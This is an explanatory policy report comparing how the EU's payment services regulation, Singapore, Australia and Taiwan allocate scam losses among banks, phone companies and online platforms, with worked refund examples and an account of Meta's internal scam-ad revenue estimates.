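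### When banks skip their checks

The regulation would also make banks liable for certain failures to check a payment, whoever the scammer pretended to be.

| What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A bank failed to check properly that the payee's name matched the account, and the payment went astray as a result | The sending bank refunds the customer, and can recover the money from the receiving bank if that bank was at fault |
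| The sending bank had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud but did not suspend the payment | The customer bears no loss |
| The receiving bank had "clear and incontrovertible" reasons to suspect fraud but paid the money into the account | The customer bears no loss |
| The sending bank cannot show that both banks monitored the payment for fraud | The sending bank refunds the customer |

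In the last three cases, a customer loses this protection only if she committed fraud herself, not if she was careless. The banks have to prove that they did what the law requires.

These rules could help victims of many scams that Article 59 leaves out, but they fall well short of a general right to a refund. A bank that monitors a payment and reasonably finds nothing suspicious owes nothing under them. An unusual payment does not by itself justify suspicion. For instant transfers, the sending bank has about ten seconds to decide and does not have to contact the customer first. The European Banking Authority is to draft technical standards for the monitoring. If these are weak, a bank could meet its duty with software that misses most scams.

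### What a bank can claim from a platform

Article 78(1a) gives banks the right of recourse against hosting services, which store content for their users and include social networks, online marketplaces and companies that host websites. A hosting service must compensate the bank "for any losses incurred or sums paid" under Articles 56 and 59 if illegal content it stores "gives rise to" a payment covered by either article, and the service "does not meet the conditions" for protection in Article 6(1) of the Digital Services Act for that content.

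The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, protects hosts from liability for what their users post. A host keeps this protection if it doesn't know about illegal content, or if it acts "expeditiously" to remove it or block access once it finds out. In a claim for damages, a host also counts as knowing if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Courts, including one in Frankfurt, are still working out how far the protection extends to scam ads.

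The content itself must be illegal. According to the recitals, this includes content that breaks national fraud law, as well as offers of financial services that break the rules on such offers. A copy of a bank's website that collects passwords should easily qualify.

The recourse rule can apply even if no bank has notified the platform of a scam. Article 78(1a) doesn't mention a notice, and a host could also learn of a scam from a user's complaint, the police or its own moderators. In practice, a notice will usually be the best proof that the host knew. Under the Digital Services Act, a notice gives the host knowledge only if it is precise enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The exact address of a fake bank page, with an explanation of why it is fake, should meet this test, but a message that "there are scams on your site" would not.

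Article 59a separately requires banks to notify the host "without undue delay" when fraud originates in online content. Banks must also share fraud information with each other, including the notices they have sent to hosts. This could matter in a recourse claim, because a bank whose customer lost money on Friday may be able to show that another bank had already reported the same page to the host on Monday.

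Neither law specifies how many hours "expeditiously" allows, and the regulation doesn't define "gives rise to". If a customer enters her phone number on a fake bank page and a scammer calls her a week later, the host might argue that the call caused the payment rather than the page. The host might also argue that it should pay less because the bank missed obvious warning signs, but the article has no rule for dividing the loss between a careless host and a careless bank.

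Two recitals also complicate the bank's claim. One says that banks' claims against other firms "should be made in accordance with national law", and the other refers to hosts that lose their protection and "become liable". A host could argue that losing its protection is not enough, and that the bank must also find a ground for liability in national law. The bank has the better argument, because Article 78(1a) says plainly that the host "shall compensate" it, and a recital cannot override an article. But national law may still govern matters such as evidence and causation.

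The regulation creates no equivalent of the card chargeback for claims against platforms, so a bank would have to either persuade the platform to pay or sue it. Few €8,000 claims would justify a lawsuit on their own, though a large bank could combine many of them.

### The same €8,000 loss, with and without a refund

Suppose a gang puts a copy of a bank's website on a hosting service. On Monday a customer spots it and tells the bank, which sends the host the address and an explanation. The host does nothing. On Friday another customer lands on the page, reads that criminals have broken into her account, and transfers €8,000 to the "safe" account listed there. She tells her bank that evening and goes to the police the next day.

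The scammers posed as her bank using a copy of its website, so the bank must refund the €8,000 unless it can prove she was grossly negligent. After refunding her, the bank has a strong claim against the host for the whole amount, because the host knew about the page that led to the payment and left it up despite having four days to remove it.

If someone had lost money on the page before Monday's notice, the bank would probably have to bear that loss, because the host did not yet know about the scam. Banks will rarely recover what they refund to the first victims of a scam page. If scammers replace their pages every day, banks could bear most of the losses, however quickly they report each page.

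Suppose a scammer clones a daughter's voice and persuades her mother to send €8,000 for bail. He also ran a fake profile in the daughter's name to make the story convincing, and the platform ignored the daughter's complaint about it. The platform may have lost its protection under the Digital Services Act, as the website host did. But Article 59 gives the mother no refund because the scammer posed as a relative, so her bank has no refund to recover from the platform. The regulation doesn't give the mother a claim against the platform either, though she might have one under national law.

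These family scams are common. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports a police warning that WhatsApp account takeovers, which scammers use to ask the owner's family for money, had nearly tripled since September. It notes that Article 59 would not cover these scams.

| What happened | Customer's refund | Bank's claim against the host under Article 78(1a) |
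|---|---|---|
| Fake bank page, and the host ignored a clear notice | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Fake bank page that the host did not know about | €8,000 | €0 |
| Cloned relative, and the banks carried out their checks | €0 | €0 |
| Cloned relative, and the bank cannot show that it monitored the payment | €8,000 | €0 |

In the last row, the mother gets her money back under Article 83, which covers monitoring. Article 78(1a) lets banks recover only what they paid under Articles 56 and 59, so her bank could not use it to recover the refund from the platform. The bank could seek compensation from the receiving bank if the failure was that bank's fault. A bank that refunded the mother out of goodwill could not recover the money from the platform under Article 78(1a) either.

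Article 107 lets countries give customers more generous refund rights, so a government could decide to cover scams in which the fraudster poses as a relative. It is unclear whether a refund required by such a national rule would count as a refund "under" Article 59. If it didn't, that country's banks would have to pay the extra refunds without being able to recover the money from platforms.

The limits on refunds matter even more for investment scams. Someone who invests after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk has generally not dealt with anyone posing as her bank, so her bank would owe her no impersonation refund and could claim nothing from the platform, even if the platform had received many complaints about the video. In Britain, most cases that start on platforms are purchase scams, which usually don't involve a fake bank either. Scammers who do pose as banks often use phone calls and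 texts, and Article 78(1a) does not apply to phone networks.

The rule might cover only a small share of the losses from scams on a platform. Suppose scams that start on one platform cost victims €100 million a year, fake banks account for €10 million of this, and the platform knew about the content behind a fifth of those losses. It would owe at most €2 million, or 2% of the total. The platform could avoid almost all of that bill by acting quickly on notices about fake banks, so it has a good reason to do so, but the rule gives it almost no reason to look for investment scams.

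The rule also does little to make hosts search for scams nobody has reported. According to its recitals, the regulation creates no general duty to monitor content or look for illegal activity. Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection just because it searches voluntarily, but if it finds a scam, it then knows about it and may have to remove it or pay for it.

### Who can advertise an investment

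The regulation deals with fake investment ads mainly through Article 59b, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They would have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for an authorisation number or similar information. Regulated financial services include banking, credit, insurance, pensions, payments and investments, including crypto. If the advertiser provided nothing, they would have to refuse the ad.

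If the advertiser provides a number, the platform must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete before running the ad, for example by checking public registers. This duty applies only if automated tools can make the assessment "in a proportionate manner". The advertiser remains solely responsible for the information's accuracy. The platform must also label the ad as financial in its public ad archive and record whether the advertiser is acting for another firm.

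Article 59b requires authorisation or registration "in a Member State or at the Union level", so a firm with a Dutch licence could satisfy it when advertising in Italy. Press reports have described the rule as stricter than this. For example, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian agency report, says that a firm would need authorisation in the country where the ad runs.

The check should stop a scammer who has no licence number, but it is less certain to stop one who copies a real firm's number from a public register. Platforms would have to confirm that the advertiser represents the firm, and the text doesn't specify how. A scammer could also avoid mentioning investment in the ad. A fake interview with a celebrity that invites viewers to join a chat group might not look like a financial ad to automated software.

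The European Commission, the EU's executive, would enforce the advertiser check using its powers under the Digital Services Act, which include fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A fine of that size would be much larger than most recourse claims, but the Commission would have to investigate first, and the money would not go to victims or their banks. A platform that skipped the check would not automatically owe a bank anything, because recourse depends on what the platform knew about the content and whether the bank had to pay a refund.

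### Phone, email and messaging companies

Communications providers, including phone, email and messaging companies, would have to take "appropriate organisational and technical measures" to detect and prevent impersonation fraud on their services. The text mentions faked caller numbers and email addresses. The companies would also have to set up a direct channel with payment providers or join an information-sharing system, warn users about new scams, and explain how to report them. They would not be allowed to scan messages indiscriminately.

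A bank cannot use Article 78(1a) against a communications provider that fails in these duties and would have to find a claim in national law. Phone networks may be the cheapest place to stop calls that fake a bank's number. The regulation requires them to act, but it does not automatically make them pay when they fail to, as it does with banks.

### What each side wanted

In 2023, the Commission proposed that banks refund customers when a scammer impersonated the bank. According to *PSD3*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Parliament wanted to add impersonation of "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature". The Council did not, and the final text covers only impersonation of the customer's own bank. Parliament's version could have covered a scammer posing as the police or a tax office. It probably would not have covered one who used AI to imitate the customer's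 daughter, because a relative is unlikely to count as an "entity".

According to Parltrack's *2023/0210(COD) Payment services in the internal market*, Parliament backed its version in April 2024 by 511 votes to 22, with 75 abstentions. Parliament also wanted online firms to pay when they failed to remove fraud they had been told about. The final recourse rule keeps part of that idea but ties it to the Digital Services Act and to narrower refunds.

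Banks broadly opposed wide refund rights and wanted platforms and phone companies to share the cost of fraud. They got a narrow refund rule and a claim against hosts, but none against phone companies. Technology companies broadly opposed new liability, arguing that the Digital Services Act already governed illegal content and that banks should remain responsible for payments. They did not block the banks' claim against hosts, but hosts would pay only for fraudulent content they knew about and would have no general duty to look for more.

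According to the recitals, the refund rule is narrow because refunding every scam would be "disproportionate and financially very costly" for payment providers and might make customers less careful. Britain's first year is weak evidence against the concern about carelessness. Cost is a better argument for a narrow rule, but the rule only determines who bears the losses, and victims bear those that banks don't refund.

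### When the rules would apply

The regulation is not yet law. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and Parliament's economic affairs committee approved it on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

The Council almost certainly adopted its position formally on 29 October 2026. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, cites the Council's voting results, which show a 27–0 vote on that date, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported the adoption the same day. The Portugal Brief gives the date as 5 November. The later date may have come from Parliament's website, which, Berryman explains, lists the Council's position only after Parliament has announced its arrival.

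The committee approved the Council's position on 1 December, according to Observador's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro* (2026). Parliament's schedule lists the final vote for 14 December. The committee's chair had promised in May to recommend the text without amendment.

The regulation would enter into force 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal. Most of its rules would apply 21 months after entry into force, and the extended name check and the liability for getting it wrong would apply after 27 months. If it were published on 15 January 2027, for example, most of the rules would apply from 4 November 2028 and the name check from 4 May 2029.

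The Commission would have to review the rules on platforms and phone companies within five years of entry into force, and the scope of impersonation refunds within seven. Banks would report how much they refunded, how much they refused and why, which should allow comparisons between countries. The reporting article does not require figures on how much banks recover from platforms, so the Commission may have to collect them separately for its review.

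## Duty-based loss sharing in Singapore and Australia

Under the schemes in Singapore and Australia, a firm pays for a scam victim's loss only if it failed in a duty to prevent scams, so victims have no general right to a refund. Singapore has applied this approach to a narrow class of phishing losses since December 2024. Australia's law is much broader and covers platforms as well as banks and phone companies, but most of its duties will not apply until 31 March 2027.

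### Singapore's list of duties

In December 2021, scammers sent texts that appeared to come from OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million. OCBC refunded them out of goodwill, but no rule set out who would pay the next time. In October 2023, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates phone companies, proposed the Shared Responsibility Framework. It took effect on 16 December 2024 as guidelines rather than an Act of Parliament.

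According to IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a loss qualifies only if the scam follows this sequence. The scammer poses as a legitimate organisation and sends the customer a link by text or another digital message. The customer follows the link to a fake website and enters her login details. The scammer then uses them to take money from her account without her approval.

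The table below lists the duties of banks and phone companies. The bank duties are those that MariBank, a Singapore digital bank, lists for its customers. The phone companies' duties come from JD Supra and Singapore Law Watch's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*.

| Firm | Duty |
|---|---|
| Bank | Block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a digital security token |
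| Bank | Send a real-time alert when someone activates a token, logs in on a new device or takes a high-risk action |
| Bank | Send real-time notices of outgoing payments |
| Bank | Offer a 24-hour channel for reporting fraud and a "kill switch" that lets customers block further payments |
| Bank | Monitor payments in real time for signs of fraud (since 16 June 2025) |
| Phone company | Accept texts that carry a sender's name only from authorised bulk-messaging firms |
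| Phone company | Filter all texts for known phishing links |

A digital token is the part of a banking app that approves payments, so a scammer who activates one on his own phone can approve payments without the customer's phone. High-risk actions include adding a payee and raising a payment limit.

MAS added the monitoring duty after the consultation because of the harm scammers cause when they drain accounts without the customers' knowledge. Large banks now hold some digital payments for 24 hours or reject them. According to The Asset, a financial magazine, this happens when an account has at least S$50,000 and a payment would bring the past day's withdrawals to more than half the balance. A scammer with access to an S$80,000 account would trigger the safeguard by taking S$41,000 in a day, but not by taking S$39,000. The Association of Banks in Singapore says that banks also look for unusual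 spending and other warning signs, including on smaller accounts.

### One S$10,000 loss and its four outcomes

Suppose a customer gets a text that seems to come from her bank, follows the link and enters her login details on a copy of the bank's website. A scammer uses those details to activate a token on his own phone and sends S$10,000 from her account to a money mule.

The bank first assesses whether it met its own duties. If it let the scammer add a payee within the 12-hour block, for example, it must refund the whole S$10,000. If the bank met all its duties, the phone company assesses its own conduct. It must pay the full loss if, for instance, it delivered a text containing a known phishing link. If neither firm failed, the customer bears the loss.

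| Bank | Phone company | Bank pays | Phone company pays | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Complied | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |
| Failed | Failed | S$10,000 | S$0 | S$0 |
| Complied | Failed | S$0 | S$10,000 | S$0 |
| Complied | Complied | S$0 | S$0 | S$10,000 |

This order avoids a problem with even splits, which can leave each firm waiting for the other to invest. The bank benefits from complying whatever the phone company does, and once the bank complies, the phone company bears the whole loss if it fails to comply. The weakness is that the phone company pays nothing when both firms fail.

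According to IMDA's infographic, a firm must pay if it breaches any duty, with no mention of whether the breach caused the loss. If firms apply this literally, failing to send an alert could cost a bank as much as failing to impose a 12-hour block. Banks would then have a strong reason to meet every duty, but no particular reason to concentrate on the controls that prevent the most fraud.

A customer whose bank and phone company both met their duties may still get a goodwill payment under the bank's own discretionary scheme, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Infocomm Media Development Authority Of Singapore Announce* (2024). An American customer would usually be better off, because Regulation E covers this type of loss even if the bank was not at fault.

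### What the framework leaves out

The framework does not cover payments that victims make themselves. A mother who sends bail money to a scammer using her daughter's cloned voice would get nothing under it, and neither would someone who invests after seeing a deepfake of Elon Musk. A scam in which the scammer uses a cloned voice to talk a customer into reading out her passcode also seems to fall outside it, because it involves no link or fake website.

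Platforms owe nothing under Singapore's framework. If a phishing link arrives through WhatsApp, the framework can still cover the loss, but the phone company's duties apply only to SMS, so the customer would be refunded only if her bank had failed in one of its duties.

Some of the banks' controls also help people whose losses the framework doesn't cover. Rahmat Lim's *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers* notes that the 24-hour hold also gives victims who authorised a payment time to reconsider and cancel it. The delay could help when a caller demands money within the hour, but only if the payment is large enough to trigger the hold.

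### Singapore's orders to platforms

Singapore regulates platforms separately under the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023. Goh (2026), a home affairs minister, said in the speech *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that about nine in ten scam cases in the first half of 2026 involved online platforms.

The Act, in force since February 2024, lets the police order online services to remove scam content after it appears. The police can also have websites blocked. Goh told Parliament in September 2026 that they had issued more than 70,000 blocking directions that year. They received only six requests to reconsider, which suggests few legitimate businesses were affected, although some owners of blocked sites may not have known they could appeal.

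The Act also allows for codes of practice and directives that require designated services to take preventive measures. The designated services are WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Apple, Google, Carousell, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The first directive, in September 2025, ordered Meta to act against scams in which fraudsters impersonated government officials on Facebook.

New codes from August 2026 go further, and platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply. Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026) reports that social media services must verify advertisers' identities and let only licensed providers run financial ads aimed at Singapore users. Messaging services must get users' consent before unknown contacts can add them to groups, which should make it harder for scammers to move victims from an ad into a fake investment club. Goh says the codes apply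 whether or not a scam uses AI.

Until recently, a platform that ignored a directive, or an order to fix a breach of a code, risked a court fine of up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. On 9 September 2026, Parliament passed a bill that raises the maximum to S$10 million and the daily fine to S$300,000 (Sun (2026), in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The bill also lets the authority impose penalties of up to S$10 million without going to court.

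The new maximum is only about twice the S$4.9 million that one victim lost in a case Goh described. But it applies to each instance of non-compliance, so the total could be much larger if a platform repeatedly fails to meet a required outcome. The EU's maximum of 6% of worldwide turnover is a stronger threat to the largest platforms because it rises with their turnover. Singapore's penalties do not compensate victims, whereas Taiwan's law can make platforms liable to victims.

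### Australia's wider duties

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 covers scams in which victims send the money themselves, so it is much broader than Singapore's loss-sharing scheme. The first regulated sectors are banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. Australian Treasury (2025) listed the platforms as social media, search engines and instant messaging services. Crypto exchanges and AI model providers are not among the first sectors.

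A regulated firm must have policies for managing scam risk and take steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. A social media company might prevent fake investment ads by verifying advertisers, detect others by comparing them with known scams, and report what it finds to the regulator. To disrupt a scam, it could suspend the ad while it investigates. The Act protects firms from liability for up to 28 days when they take proportionate steps like this in good faith. Responding includes giving users a way to report scams and make complaints.

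Australia's main standard is "reasonable steps", as Corrs' *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* explains. What is reasonable depends on factors such as the firm's size, its customers and the scams it faces. Industry codes add specific requirements, but following a code does not guarantee that a firm has done enough. An Australian bank therefore has to judge what else a regulator might expect, unlike a Singapore bank, which can check its systems against five duties.

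The Act has two levels of civil penalty. When the Act passed, the maximum for a company that breached the duties to prevent, detect, disrupt and respond to scams was the greatest of about A$52.7 million, three times the benefit it gained from the breach, and 30% of its turnover during the breach. For breaches of the codes or of the governance and reporting duties, the maximum was the greatest of about A$10.5 million, three times the benefit, and 10% of turnover. Regulators must go to court to obtain these penalties.

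### A complaint against three firms

Suppose a man clicks on a deepfake investment ad, takes calls from a supposed adviser and transfers A$20,000. He complains first to the firms involved. If they don't resolve the complaint, he can take it to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an independent body that already handles disputes with banks and will also hear scam complaints against platforms and phone companies. AFCA can consider what each firm did and order compensation. He can also sue for damages.

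AFCA might decide that the platform ignored reports about the ad, the phone company failed to block calls from a number it knew was suspicious, and the bank overlooked an obvious warning sign. If it held them 50%, 20% and 30% responsible, the platform would pay A$10,000, the phone company A$4,000 and the bank A$6,000. However convincing the deepfake was, the man would get no compensation if all three had taken reasonable steps.

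Complaints will be harder to resolve when the victim doesn't know which firms the scammer used. Galvin and Kiley, two Australian lawyers, expect victims to claim from their bank without helping it identify the platform or phone company. In the example, a victim who pursued only the bank could receive A$6,000 if the bank had to pay just its own share. If the bank had to pay the full A$20,000, it would need a way to recover the rest.

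AFCA also has to coordinate with the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which normally handles complaints about phone companies. The two bodies made an agreement on scam complaints in September 2026 (Libatique, 2026, *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*).

Only the preliminary parts of the framework had taken effect by December 2026. The order designating the first sectors came into force on 23 May, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and the government published draft codes for consultation five days later. Regulated firms have had to belong to the complaints scheme since 1 September. Most of their duties should apply from 31 March 2027 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and AFCA will begin hearing complaints under the framework that month (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*).

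### What the loss figures can show

In the first half of 2026, reported scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% from a year earlier, to about 16,800, and losses fell by 17.9%, to about S$411 million. Both had also fallen in 2025.

The loss-sharing framework may have contributed, but these totals include investment scams and other frauds it does not cover. Singapore also introduced many other measures. In 2025, it gave police the power to restrict likely victims' bank accounts, began limiting mules' access to banking and phone services, and set up a team to trace cryptocurrency. Some of the phone companies' measures came earlier. IMDA credits a compulsory register of text senders with cutting scam-text cases by 70% in three months in 2023, before regulators proposed the framework.

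Scam cases on the designated online services fell by about 37% between 2024 and 2025, after the first platform codes began. The codes may have helped, but comparing these services with ones that had no code would be more informative. The banks' S$50,000 threshold could also help test whether the holds work. If they do, losses from rapidly drained accounts should be lower just above the threshold than just below it, after allowing for the difference in balances.

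A simple before-and-after comparison of losses would be a misleading way to judge Australia's new law. Reported losses fell from about A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, before Parliament passed the Act. Templeman (2025), a government MP, linked the decline to the National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in 2023. Losses then rose to A$2.18 billion in 2025, according to The Adviser's *Scams prevention starts outside the perimeter* (2026), a sponsored article citing the centre's report. The Act's main duties did not yet apply, so it explains little of either change, though some firms may have started preparing early.

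### Clear duties or automatic refunds

Like a negligence rule, a duty-based rule gives firms a strong reason to comply but little financial reason to do more. Suppose phishing costs a bank's customers S$10 million a year. The rules require a control that would cost the bank S$2 million and prevent S$4 million of losses. Without that control, the bank would be liable for all the losses. A second control, which the rules don't require, would cost S$1 million and prevent another S$3 million.

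| Rule | Liability avoided with the required control | Further liability avoided with the second control |
|---|---|---|
| Bank pays only if it breaches a duty | S$10m | S$0 |
| Bank refunds every loss | S$4m | S$3m |
| Bank pays half of every refund | S$2m | S$1.5m |

Under the duty-based rule, the bank gains S$8 million by installing the required control, which removes all of its liability. It would then lose S$1 million by adding the second control, even though that control would save customers three times its cost. Under either refund rule, the bank would recover the cost of the second control.

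Banks also want to keep customers and satisfy supervisors, which may explain why Singapore's banks say they monitor accounts below the S$50,000 threshold. Regulators can also add the second control to the list, but that takes time. Singapore's banks became responsible for the monitoring duty 20 months after the original consultation began, and scammers can change their methods much faster than that.

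Australia's broader standard could reduce this problem. If a control costs S$1 million and prevents S$3 million of losses, a regulator might reasonably expect a large bank to have it even if no code mentions it. But firms can't be sure in advance what is enough, and complaints will involve more argument.

Fault-based rules also make victims depend on evidence that firms hold. A customer can show that she received a text, but not whether the phone company's filter was working or when the bank first detected the scammer's device. In Singapore, the bank and the phone company initially assess their own conduct. Gerald Giam, an opposition MP, has proposed an independent investigator. Under Britain's mandate, a victim of a covered scam does not have to show that either bank did anything wrong.

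Even full compliance may not help the customer much, because a bank can send a fraud alert on time and still leave the customer unable to stop the payment. In a question published in Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), the MP Gabriel Lam raised the case of unauthorised payments that go through within seconds despite fraud alerts.

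Baker McKenzie reports that the Australian government has consulted on automatic compensation for scam losses under A$3,000. This makes administrative sense because investigating three firms could easily cost more than the claim. But refunds seem most likely to make people careless about small purchase scams, so the scheme would be a useful test of whether they do.

### Arguments over a general refund right

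Singapore's government emphasises customers' responsibility to protect themselves. IMDA's infographic calls their vigilance "the first line of defense", and Goh cited moral hazard as a difficulty with a proposed recovery fund for victims. He also said that police recover only a fraction of what scammers take and that money from different crimes gets mixed together.

Those last two points are good objections to a fund that relies on recovered money, but they don't apply to refunds paid by banks or platforms. The moral hazard argument applies to both the fund and refunds, though it is fairly weak for phishing because the victim thinks she is dealing with her own bank. Several MPs pressed for more compensation. Elysa Chen asked the government to consider extending the framework to more types of scam and to crypto platforms, and letting victims sue firms that break the rules. Goh said these ideas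 were outside the scope of the bill, but did not reject them.

Stephen Jones, the minister who introduced Australia's bill, argued against copying Britain's refund rule because it puts the cost on banks and leaves out platforms and phone companies. He wanted every industry that scammers use to have a reason to prevent scams. Australian Treasury's *Second reading speech to Parliament House* (2024) calls this a "whole-of-ecosystem approach".

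Consumer groups, including CHOICE and the Consumer Action Law Centre, wanted banks to refund victims first and then divide the cost with the other firms. They argued that it was unfair to expect someone who had just lost their savings to pursue several large companies. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial services, found that customers of the four largest banks bore 96% of scam losses in the 2021–22 financial year. Independent Australia's *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article, makes a similar complaint about the new framework.

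Jones's objection to the British rule is much weaker against this proposal, because platforms and phone companies could still have to pay. The bank would have to show what they did wrong, but it has more money, expertise and evidence than the victim. If the bank could not show this, it would bear the loss, so banks have good reason to oppose the proposal.

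## Scam advertising on Meta and Taiwan's advertiser-verification law

In Taiwan, a platform that knows about a scam ad and leaves it up may have to compensate the victims. Large platforms there must also verify every advertiser's identity. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has avoided requiring verification for all advertisers in most other countries. Its internal documents show how staff weighed the revenue from scam ads against the cost of stopping them.

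Reuters began reporting on the documents in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the first articles, and Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, carries a later article about advertiser verification. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view" of how the company deals with fraud.

### How a scam ad wins an auction

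Suppose a scammer makes a deepfake of Elon Musk recommending a trading scheme. He opens an advertising account, which on Meta usually requires only an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. He uploads the video, adds a link, and chooses a budget and the countries where the ad will run. He can describe the people he wants to reach or let Meta's software find them.

Meta then runs an auction for each space in a user's feed. The winner depends mainly on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality score and the software's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. The software bases this estimate on earlier responses, so if retired men click on the Musk video, more retired men will see it. Meta acknowledges in its documents that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The link in a scam ad typically leads to a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details,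 according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

Scammers can often outbid honest firms. In a hypothetical auction, 1,000 clicks bring an honest broker ten customers worth $300 each, so the broker can pay up to $3 a click. The same clicks bring a scammer only two victims, but each loses $5,000, so the scammer can pay up to $10. If the ads are otherwise equal, the scammer wins by paying just over $3 a click. Meta earns about $3,000, at least as much as it would from the broker, and bears none of the victims' $10,000 loss directly.

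David Agranovich, a security director at Meta, argues in The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* that scams damage trust in the company's advertising business. That is probably true, but the damage is spread over years, while Meta receives the scammer's payment for ads immediately.

### What the estimates measured

| Meta's internal estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|
| $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Projected revenue from ads for scams and banned goods and services, including illegal gambling |
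| 15 billion a day | Showings of "higher risk" scam ads, which have clear signs of fraud |
| $7 billion a year | Revenue from those higher-risk ads |
| $3.5 billion every six months | Revenue from scam ads with higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure |
| 22 billion a day | Scam attempts without a paid ad, such as fake Marketplace listings and dating profiles |

The $7 billion figure is a better starting point for estimating what Meta earns from fraud than the $16 billion figure, which is the most quoted but covers more than scams. Stone called the $16 billion figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give Reuters a corrected number.

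The 15 billion figure is the number of times users saw these ads, not the number of different ads. Dividing the $7 billion by a year of showings gives about $1.28 per thousand. At that price, $10,000 taken from one victim would buy nearly 8 million more showings.

None of these figures measures victims' losses. Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026) cites FTC data showing that Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, with more lost on Facebook than on any other platform. That total includes scams that didn't involve ads. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that one in three successful American scams involved its platforms.

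Reuters also reports that a British regulator linked Meta to 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023. That figure is probably a share of cases rather than losses, because the regulator found that all online platforms together accounted for 30% of losses.

### Which advertisers Meta banned

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. If the estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and all 100 could keep advertising.

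A high threshold protects honest businesses from losing their accounts by mistake. But a firm that chose 95% only by weighing wrongful bans against missed fraudsters would be treating one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as one missed fraudster. If Meta had to pay for victims' losses, each missed fraudster would cost it more, which would give it a reason to lower the threshold.

In 2024 Meta began charging suspected scammers below the threshold more to win an auction. Suppose the scammer in the example above has to pay twice as much as other bidders. He still beats the broker, at a little over $6 a click, and keeps almost $4,000 of the victims' $10,000. Meta's income from the ad doubles. If he has to pay four times as much, winning would cost him over $12 a click, and he would drop out. These penalties stop the less profitable scams first and can raise Meta's income from the rest. Stone said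 that in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly, which suggests Meta lost more from ads it no longer sold than it gained from higher prices.

Meta also banned small advertisers for promoting financial fraud only after flagging them at least eight times. Some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being banned.

### What Meta expected to pay in fines

Meta staff expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to, according to the same document. Stone denied that this was company policy.

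For the first half of 2025, managers told the team vetting suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. That would have let the team remove less than 4% of the $3.5 billion, even if it had blocked no honest ads. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could be because there were fewer scams or because people gave up reporting them. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

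Meta's experience in China suggests it could have moved faster. Scams and other banned content accounted for 19% of its Chinese ad revenue before a special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

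### What Taiwan requires

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act became law on 31 July 2024. It applies to large advertising platforms, and the first official list named Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok, according to *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners. The duties to verify and disclose advertisers' identities began on 1 January 2025.

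Platforms must verify both the advertiser and whoever pays for the ad. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容* lists the accepted methods. An advertiser who applies online sends a copy of an identity document and passes one further check, such as a bank-account match, a biometric scan or a live video call with random questions. On these calls, the platform must guard against masks and prerecorded or simulated video. A one-time passcode also counts as the further check, but it may prove little more than control of a phone.

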